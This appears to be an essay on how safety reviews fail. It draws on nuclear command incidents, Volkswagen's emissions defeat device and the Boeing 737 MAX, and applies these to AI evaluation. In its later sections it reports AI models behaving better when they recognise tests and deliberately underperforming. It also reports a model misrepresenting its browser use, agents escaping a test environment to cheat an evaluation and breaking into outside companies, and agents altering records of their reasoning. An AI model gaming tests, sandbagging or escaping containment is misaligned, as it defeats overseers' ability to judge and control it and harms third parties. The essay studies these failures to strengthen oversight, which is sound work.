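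The board was much happier with the Navy's inspections. Inspectors examined one submarine crew at a time and had to cite a specific written rule for each finding. People from seaman to commanding officer told the board that these inspections worked. Their opinions are encouraging, but they don't measure what share of problems the inspections caught.

### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

After the Minot incident, the Air Force made its inspections harder. The Washington Times (2009) reported that missile wings at Malmstrom in Montana and at Minot failed inspections in 2008. This was an improvement in one sense, because inspectors were now finding faults, but the pressure also did harm.

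Officers who operate nuclear missiles took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers, mostly by phone. Its investigators had discovered this by accident when they found test material on phones they searched in a drug inquiry.

The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reported that the inquiry had grown to include 100 officers. The possible cheating went back to November 2011. Investigators reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, about two in five of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating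 and not reported it.

The officers cheated because they wanted to score 100%. "None cheated to pass an exam," writes Lowther (2015), who served on the investigation team, in *A year later*. Commanders sometimes used the scores as the only way to choose between candidates for promotion, and officers feared that one mistake could damage their careers. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that the investigators also blamed mixed messages from leaders, who had demanded high scores while "tacitly condoning" help for colleagues who might fall short.

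The tighter inspections after 2007 were meant to make one test more honest, but current and former officers told Lowther that the inspections had contributed to dishonesty on another. The missile force was short of staff, and its leaders had responded to earlier mistakes by adding scrutiny instead of people.

The cheating may have made a pass only slightly less informative. When 472 officers across the missile force took a new exam, 95.6% passed, which the Air Force said was in line with past results (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*). The officers knew that the retest was coming and that it mattered, but the result is still consistent with the claim that most of them could pass honestly. The cheating was a bigger problem for perfect scores, because commanders could no longer tell who had earned one.

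The Air Force found no evidence of cheating at its other two missile bases. But investigators there asked crews about it and did not search their phones, which they had done at Malmstrom. Even the five Malmstrom officers who knew about the cheating but had not taken part had kept quiet. The finding at the other bases therefore deserves little weight, as reporters at the briefing said.

The Air Force's remedies were sensible. It began recording only pass or fail, then replaced the monthly tests with extra practice in a simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being suspended. It also planned to watch crews at work in the field. But outsiders now know less about nuclear inspections, because since 2017 the Air Force has classified the grades, passes as well as failures. It said that publishing them might reveal weaknesses to enemies. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists,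 quoted in *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (Aftergood, 2017), pointed out that decades of published results had caused no reported harm, and that the change conveniently hid embarrassing failures.

### Cars that recognised the emissions test

People can also design machines to behave differently in a test. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In this laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected it from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

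In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars during ordinary driving. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

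Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulators tested the repaired cars, found that emissions were still too high, and threatened not to approve the next year's models. In September 2015 the company admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The laboratory test had practically no chance of detecting this fault. Repeating it would not have helped, because even after 1,000 clean results, regulators would have learned nothing about how the vehicles performed on the road.

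Manufacturers can produce a similar gap without cheating. In 2016 the British government tested 37 diesel models and found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's. But on the road, the newest cars emitted about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on average. Engineers had designed them to do well under the laboratory test conditions. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

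### How often AI models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Nobody needs to program a model to detect tests, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their cars. A model learns about AI tests from its training text, and it can recognize test scenarios because they are often tidier or more dramatic than real work.

One of several ways to measure how well models recognize tests is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, picked at random, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. Models released since then are probably better at this.

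Another way is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The training cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and in one experimental training run such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also showed that models misbehaved less because they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, but nobody can say exactly how much.

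Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning misses some cases, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In spring 2026, Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition inside Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. The problem had already affected an outside review in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo tried out early versions of the model and saw so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. Apollo could have run its usual tests and reported a reassuring score, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

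The effect of these rates depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 scenarios and recognises a random 20.6% of them. Discarding those leaves 794 clean results, and the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour rises only from 0.30% to 0.38%. But suppose instead that 50 of the scenarios test for sabotage, and the model recognises all 50 and no others. Its overall recognition rate is just 5%, yet the evaluators have learned nothing about whether it would commit sabotage in real use. An average rate can be very misleading, so developers should report the rate for each kind of test.

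If a model suspects a test in 20% of evaluations, that is more worrying when it almost never suspects one in real use than when it also does so in 20% of real conversations, since equal rates mean it isn't treating the two differently. Recognizing a test also doesn't affect the results if the model would have behaved the same anyway, so experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested are more informative than counts of how often it mentions a test.

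People who work on evaluations disagree about how bad the situation is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, agreed that results are hard to extend beyond the settings of a test, but thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Both can be right, because a model with no long-term plan has less reason to keep up an act across many different tests. Passing those tests is therefore still some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence for models that are better at spotting tests.

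### Searching for a fault that someone planted

Planting known faults is the only direct way to measure a detection rate. Airport security agencies do this with undercover testers. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had tried to take mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints 70 times and had succeeded 67 times, so the screeners had caught about 4% of the attempts. Millions of passengers had passed through the same checkpoints without an attack, but nobody could have learned from that record how much the screeners were missing.

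AI researchers have started to run similar exercises. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to get high scores from the automated system used to rate the model in training, including by exploiting that system's mistakes. Three teams discovered this. The fourth team, which did not, could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Many outside evaluators are in a position closer to the fourth team's.

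Three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 19% to 99%. Even that range assumes the teams were equivalent, but they had different access, and they all investigated the same fault. The exercise showed that good auditors can find a hidden objective, but not how often they will.

In a less successful exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, one group trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second group tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Its best method was to train the models further on the task, which brought the underperforming ones up to their full ability. But this sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

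A test of auditors should include some sound models to check for false alarms. Auditors who know that every model has a fault will keep looking until they find something, and they might accuse a sound model just as readily. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic gave an auditor five models without saying which were faulty. Three would sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and two were harmless. The auditor used a lighter version of the checks that Anthropic runs before it releases a model, so the exercise is unusually relevant to real approvals. But Anthropic had not trained the three faulty models to hide, so they were easier to catch than the kind people fear most. With only three faulty models in the sample, even an auditor who caught them all might have a true detection rate as low as 37%.

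Auditors would have to find 59 planted faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that a review catches at least 95% of a certain kind of fault. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a public collection for testing automated auditors, comes close to that number with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, though repeats of the same behaviour aren't fully independent trials. Models with planted faults had sometimes confessed when asked, so these were trained not to. Some automated auditors made too little use of a helpful tool, some couldn't separate the important evidence from the rest, and some had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The last two failures resemble those at Minot.

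A measured detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A hidden behaviour that researchers add in a few days of extra training may be easier or harder to find than one that develops during a model's normal training, and nobody yet has enough naturally occurring cases to compare. A high detection rate is therefore only modest reassurance, but reviewers who miss the faults their colleagues thought of will probably miss others, so a low rate is a serious warning.

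### Choosing between the remedies

Surprise inspections, monitoring in real use and planted faults deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | Special preparation before a visit | Good behaviour that begins when the inspectors arrive, and bad habits they don't recognise |
| Monitoring in real use | Differences between the test and ordinary operation | Rare harms that haven't happened yet, and anything nobody records |
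| Planted faults | Weaknesses in the reviewers and their methods | Faults unlike the planted ones |

Surprise inspections work best against cherry-picking. The Air Force adopted them after 2007, and Minot's bomb wing passed its first, a ten-day inspection of 14 areas (Air & Space Forces Magazine). That pass was stronger evidence than one with 18 months' warning. But the inspection was a surprise only on the first day, and the crews knew inspectors were watching for the other nine. All three missile wings, including Malmstrom, also passed shorter no-notice inspections in December 2009. The first known signs of exam cheating date from about two years later, and an inspection of weapons handling would not have revealed the cheating anyway.

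Frequent inspections also take time away from the work. By 2011 the Defense Science Board was recommending fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, as Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*.

Unannounced testing makes almost no difference for AI models, because they don't use advance notice to prepare or to select their best crew, as an organisation might. A model recognises a test from its content, so evaluators need to make the test look like ordinary use. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests built from real user conversations with identifying details removed. Its models found these much harder to recognise than conventional tests. The work also revealed an odd form of deception in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

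Monitoring in real use almost completely avoids the problem of systems recognizing tests, and road measurements are how Volkswagen was caught. But by then people are already exposed to the harm. Volkswagen's cars had been on American roads for about five years before the university's engineers measured them. Such exposure may be tolerable for a model that occasionally misreports where an answer came from, but not for one that might help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers can reduce the exposure by first monitoring a model inside the company or giving it to a small group of users, although rare failures may not appear until many more people use it.

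Planted faults are the best choice for someone who has to decide before release, because they measure the share of faults that reviewers catch. They should be routine, and developers should publish the failures along with the successes. At airports, software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the screeners notice. The screeners know that this happens but not when, so they have to treat every bag as a possible test. An AI developer could add known examples of misconduct to the records that its human and model monitors review, and publish the share they catch.

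## Reviewing the whole system: safeguards, warning systems and operators

Reviewers can find every part of a system acceptable and still approve a dangerous system. If each team tests only its own part, nobody tests how the parts affect each other. When one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This happened at Goldsboro when the bomber broke up. A safeguard is itself a piece of equipment or a procedure, so it can also start an accident.

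Large systems have too many combinations of parts to check one by one, so reviewers have to judge which interactions matter. In 1981 the system that processed US missile warnings had more than 10 million software instructions and 84 computers, which formed 3,486 possible pairs. In 1979 and 1980 the system had produced two kinds of false alarm that earlier reviewers had apparently not thought to look for.

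### How the warning system dealt with false indications

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US and Canadian command in Colorado, collected data from satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and from radars that track the missile. It sent its analysis to SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. For missiles launched from submarines, these three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly. Their officers could therefore compare two displays, and a false signal was fully convincing only if it appeared on both.

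When an indication needed discussion, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by phone. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a real threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president. Two senators investigated the system after the 1980 alarms, and Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published the official counts:

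| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible attack about every four days. Every routine conference followed either a real physical event that the sensors had detected or a change in the sensors' settings. Computers and communications equipment could also generate false messages, but nobody kept records of these before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year. Anyone judging the system by the conference counts would have had no data on the kind of fault that caused the June alarms.

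### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data moved to the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

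NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the checks that followed in a memo to President Carter, included among the White House papers in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. According to Brown, officials conclusively dismissed the threat in less than six minutes, and nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

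The National Security Archive gives a less reassuring account, which is hard to reconcile with the one in Brown's memo to the president. It reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles.

Brown acknowledged that the incident seriously concerned him, but he also found "considerable reassurance" in it because people had overridden the computer's mistake. That was a fair reading of the response, but he went further and told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". The remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating the connection and warning everyone in advance.

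NORAD's investigators spent about four months on the incident and could not reproduce the failure. Its commander still wrote that "stringent safeguards" would preclude a repetition, whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, according to a letter released by the National Security Archive. Such a claim can be reasonable even when the cause is unknown. If engineers move all testing to a separate building with no connection to the live system, they don't need to know how the test data got into the live system. But NORAD hadn't yet built its separate test centre, so it was relying on people to follow a procedure.

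On 5 March 1980, during a simulation at a new radar site, a computer treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and test data again went out as real. The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) show that the new precautions did some good. A general was monitoring each test, the participants in the second had received 72 hours' notice, and no forces reacted. Brown had told Carter that such an event couldn't happen, but the rule had only made it less dangerous.

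### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next alarms, which were unrelated to test data, began on 28 May, when a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while one at the backup centre showed 9,000. Officers took no alert action, though NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later the fault returned for much longer. The following sequence combines the senators' report with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter.

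| Time since the first false display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display, which had cleared, showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and its duty officer called a missile display conference |
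| Shortly afterwards | A display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed |
| Later in the conference | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Officers at every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The alert still continued for half an hour. The duty officer called the higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this automatically set off further precautions. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

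Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a machine that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. Borning (1987), a computer scientist, also sees the shared format as part of the problem. The broken chip would have caused little trouble if the line check had used a different kind of message, so a safeguard against line failures had made a chip failure much worse.

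NORAD could not see the mistake because its own display received data by another route and showed no missiles. NORAD also had no way of knowing what it was sending to everyone else. Someone who inspected the sensors, the main computer and NORAD's display that night would have found all of them working.

After 3 June, engineers added a program to catch the error if it happened again. They also ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. On 6 June the error happened again, the new program didn't stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

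Brown now told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". The points he recommended for answering questions were much more confident. There he claimed that human safeguards would catch every false alert, however it arose, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data (Brown, 1980, *False Missile Alerts*). He seems to have sincerely trusted the safeguards, since he praised them in both memos. But the handful of false alarms that people had caught was too little evidence to claim that there was "no chance" of such an action.

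The later repairs were better because they changed how the parts worked together. NORAD sent its line checks in a different format, added a display of its outgoing messages, and had software compare each message with the data behind it. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but after the change the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

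### What earlier reviews had examined

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had issued three reports on NORAD's computers between September 1978 and March 1980. GAO found serious problems. For example, eight contractors and four Air Force offices shared responsibility for the new system, and its standard-issue computers were so inadequate that NORAD had postponed 49 requirements. GAO recommended central management, new computers and a more reliable electricity supply.

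GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the November and June failures preventable and blamed them on faulty procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. Its summary of the three earlier reports' recommendations mentions neither problem. The auditors had been right that the system was poor, but following most of their advice might not have prevented either false alarm. Better management might have led someone to notice the line checks, but a new computer could just as easily have sent the same kind of message.

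NORAD also spent $16 million on the separate test centre, which gave it a much stronger reason to say that test data would stay out of the live system. The wider problems took longer to fix. GAO (1985) testified that the warning system still used incompatible computers, and the summary in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* adds that false events had continued. *Defense Acquisition Board Should Address NORAD's Computer Deficiencies* reports that around 1990 NORAD accepted new communications hardware that failed to meet 12 specifications, although it knew that its other new systems would depend on that hardware.

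### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

Scott Sagan, who wrote about the Minot flight, studied such incidents in military archives and concluded that organisations cannot make nuclear weapons as safe as their leaders believe. His 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene.

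*Limits of safety* (1995), a conference paper, gives the argument in three parts:

- **Redundancy.** In a complex organisation, extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail together.
- **Tight coupling.** When one system fails, others quickly fail too, because there is little time or slack between them.
- **Blocked learning.** People protect the interests of their own part of the organisation, which limits what anyone learns from accidents and near-accidents.

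Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe if the safeguard can itself cause accidents. Suppose a dangerous event happens once a year, each safeguard independently misses 1% of such events, and each safeguard causes an accident of its own once every 500 years. With one safeguard, there would be an accident about every 83 years. A second lengthens this to about 244 years, but a third shortens it to about 167. By then, nearly all the accidents come from the safeguards.

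The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there as an extra safeguard. Its crew were monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if contact with the base was lost, they could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. If one of the aircraft's bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, the evidence would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

People add to the problem when they rely too much on redundancy. Sagan writes in The American Scholar that each new precaution adds complexity and gives operators false confidence, which he calls "the problem of redundancy problem".

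The alarm of 3 October 1979 shows how little slack the warning system had. A radar detected an old rocket body falling from orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, received a call at four in the morning. In a document quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalled wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

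Sagan's opponents, known as high-reliability theorists, were mainly researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. These organisations did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. The researchers credited backup equipment and people, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. One of them, Todd La Porte, objected that Sagan had overstated their position. He said they had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never promised that others could avoid accidents entirely.

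The NORAD alarms support parts of both theories. The direct sensor data provided successful redundancy because they didn't pass through the faulty machine. Trained officers used them to reject the warnings within minutes, much as a high-reliability theorist would expect. The officers also learned something from the November alarm, since NORAD launched no fighters in June.

But the line checks are a clear example of a safeguard that created a new danger, and the record of learning from such mistakes is poor. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, operators at a New Jersey radar were running a test that simulated a missile from Cuba when a satellite came into view, and they mistakenly reported a real launch towards Florida. NORAD was still testing simulated attacks on its live warning system 17 years later. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan's broader criticism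 was that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual and avoided asking who had designed a system in which either could matter so much.

One difficulty with Sagan's argument is that he counts a near-accident as a sign of danger, while his critics can say that the safeguards worked. A better test is how many safeguards were left, whether they were really independent, and whether the same mistake happened again after the repair. On the last question, the incidents of March and June 1980 support Sagan's view. Later failures seem to support his critics, because false warnings continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command.

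### What the absence of a nuclear accident shows

As far as the public knows, no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident and no country has launched one by mistake in the 81 years since 1945. If we treat each year as a trial, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3.6% a year. The record is therefore strong evidence against extremely pessimistic estimates. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of going 81 years without either event would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

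This record is much weaker evidence against smaller risks that would still be alarming. If the risk were 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of 81 years without a disaster, but also a 63% chance of at least one in the next hundred. The risk also varied from year to year, because the weapons, the warning systems and the number of nuclear-armed countries all changed, and a false alarm is far more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet week. The record of the worst outcome is also biased, since a nuclear war might have left few people to study it.

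Near-accidents give more information because they show how far events went. Hart and Goldwater were probably right to insist that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. No bomber taxied, and an attack would have required many more steps under the control of senior leaders. SAC had a good reason to start engines early, since its bombers might have had only minutes to escape.

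Those later steps might not have worked in worse circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. In a crisis, officers would have had more reason to believe a false warning, leaders would have expected an attack, and bombers might already have been on higher alert. Tension could weaken several human safeguards at once. A Soviet missile test at the wrong moment could have had a similar effect, because the sensors would have detected a real launch.

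Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by the "complacency" with which officials handled false alarms. The senators worried that an attacker might send false data to cause confusion before attacking. A review that measures only how often officers reject false warnings would give a perfect score to officers who reject every warning.

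### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces

Governments occasionally try to examine these problems in a single review. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes fail-safe reviews as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a country's nuclear weapon systems. Reviewers look for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A country can carry out such a review without negotiating with its rivals, which makes it easier to arrange than an arms treaty.

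In the early 1990s the Defense Department appointed a Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee issued its final report in 1992, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) now makes a copy publicly available. Congress required another independent review about thirty years later, in the 2022 National Defense Authorization Act, after NTI campaigned for one. That review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, and ended with a briefing to Congress in 2024.

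The public knows little more than that about the second review. Secrecy is easy to defend because a list of weaknesses in nuclear command would help an attacker. But outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found a serious fault or whether anyone fixed it, so knowing that a review took place should give them very little confidence. The government could safely publish the number of recommendations, the share it had accepted, and the share it had carried out.

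### The Boeing 737 MAX

The reviewers of the 737 MAX approved three related decisions without properly considering them together. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

MCAS relied on one wing-angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing considered this acceptable because it had rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Designers don't normally have to ensure that the failure of one component can't cause a hazard rated only as major.

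That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. Official guidance allowed about four seconds for this. According to the House transportation committee's staff, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing's test of how pilots would respond to a fault was also too simple. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the tail movement without simulating a broken sensor. In flight, the bad sensor reading that moved the tail would also shake the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots would have to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this. One broken sensor could therefore cause the emergency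 and make the pilots less reliable as a safeguard against it.

The original version of MCAS acted only when the sensor showed a high angle and another instrument measured a strong manoeuvring force. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a bad reading, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

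This change should have prompted a review of the earlier decisions. With more than four times as much movement, pilots had less time to respond, which made their response a weaker safeguard and reliance on a single sensor harder to justify. Boeing reconsidered the hazard but kept the rating. Seattle Times reporters found in 2019 that some FAA engineers had still believed the limit was 0.6 degrees. Later that year, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, which made it even harder for the agency to assess the system as a whole.

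Pilots could sometimes save the aircraft. The night before the crash off Indonesia, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric control of the tail, and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, and the next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. In Ethiopia, the pilots also switched off the electric control, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand.

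Boeing's repair changed how the sensors, software and pilots interact. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### The AI tests that reached real organisations

AI developers testing whether a model can break into computers have good reason to switch off safeguards that would make it refuse, because they want to see its full ability. This choice is sound if the test environment is isolated, because the model can then attack only imitation targets. But with the safeguards off, a mistake about isolation can turn the test into a real attack.

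Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attackers. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that they were probably its own agents. The agents had also breached a second company.

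The assumption that failed was that the agents were isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had been passing notes for months before the attack, so there had been plenty of time to discover that the assumption was false.

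The number of agents affects the risk even if they don't cooperate. Suppose reviewers correctly estimate that one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of the environment. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough to let hundreds out. Reviewers who approve the environment for a single agent would therefore know little about whether it is safe for the whole group.

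Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The models were running without the safety monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Both companies had removed some of the protection against a danger while trying to measure it.

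These incidents show that a release evaluation can miss much of the risk if it considers only the product customers use. They don't prove that the public versions would do the same, since those have more safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He thought running them without safeguards was "potentially a factor" in some incidents, though he did not name a specific case (Gioino).

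The investigations also have weaknesses. GovAI's Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to examine the records "super, super unreliable". Because investigators use AI tools, any blind spots that related models share can weaken an investigation as well as the monitoring.

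In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work. Stopping the run was an improvement on July, but the episode resembles one in March 1980, when test data again went out as real four months after officials had supposedly made this impossible.

AI developers could learn from NORAD's repairs. A separate team could watch everything that leaves the test environment, using equipment the agents can't reach, just as NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages. Before switching off any safeguards, the team could plant a harmless escape attempt to see whether the monitors notice it. Developers could also physically disconnect the most dangerous tests, as NORAD did when it built its test centre. Besides requiring equipment, this has the drawback that a model may more easily recognise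 a test with no internet access. That drawback is probably acceptable for a model that can break into real companies, and developers can study its ordinary behaviour separately with the safeguards on.

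## Finding out who chose, paid and informed the reviewers

Independence in a safety review involves at least four things. Reviewers are financially independent if their income doesn't depend on the result. They have career independence if they can't lose a promotion or their next job over an unwelcome finding. They also need access to anything that would reveal a fault, including things the developer would rather not show them. And they need their own methods, because reviewers who only reread the developer's analysis will probably repeat its mistakes.

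A review can fail if the company under review chose the reviewers, paid them or supplied their information. The FAA engineers who approved the Boeing 787's battery had no financial stake in it, but they relied on the manufacturer's nail test. Boeing employed some of the people who did certification work for the FAA on the 737 MAX.

### Officers who reviewed their own service's weapons

In 1990, a House Armed Services Committee expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell found that careers were the main problem in reviews of nuclear weapons. Two groups shared much of the work. One coordinated each weapon project, including trade-offs between safety and performance, and the other checked weapons against safety standards. The service that would use the weapon always chaired both groups, and most members reported to that service.

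An officer in such a group who objected to a missile would be delaying something his superiors wanted. A newer committee, created in 1989 to bring safety concerns to senior officials, had the same weakness. Its chairman, a one-star admiral, was outranked by some members, who had two stars. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

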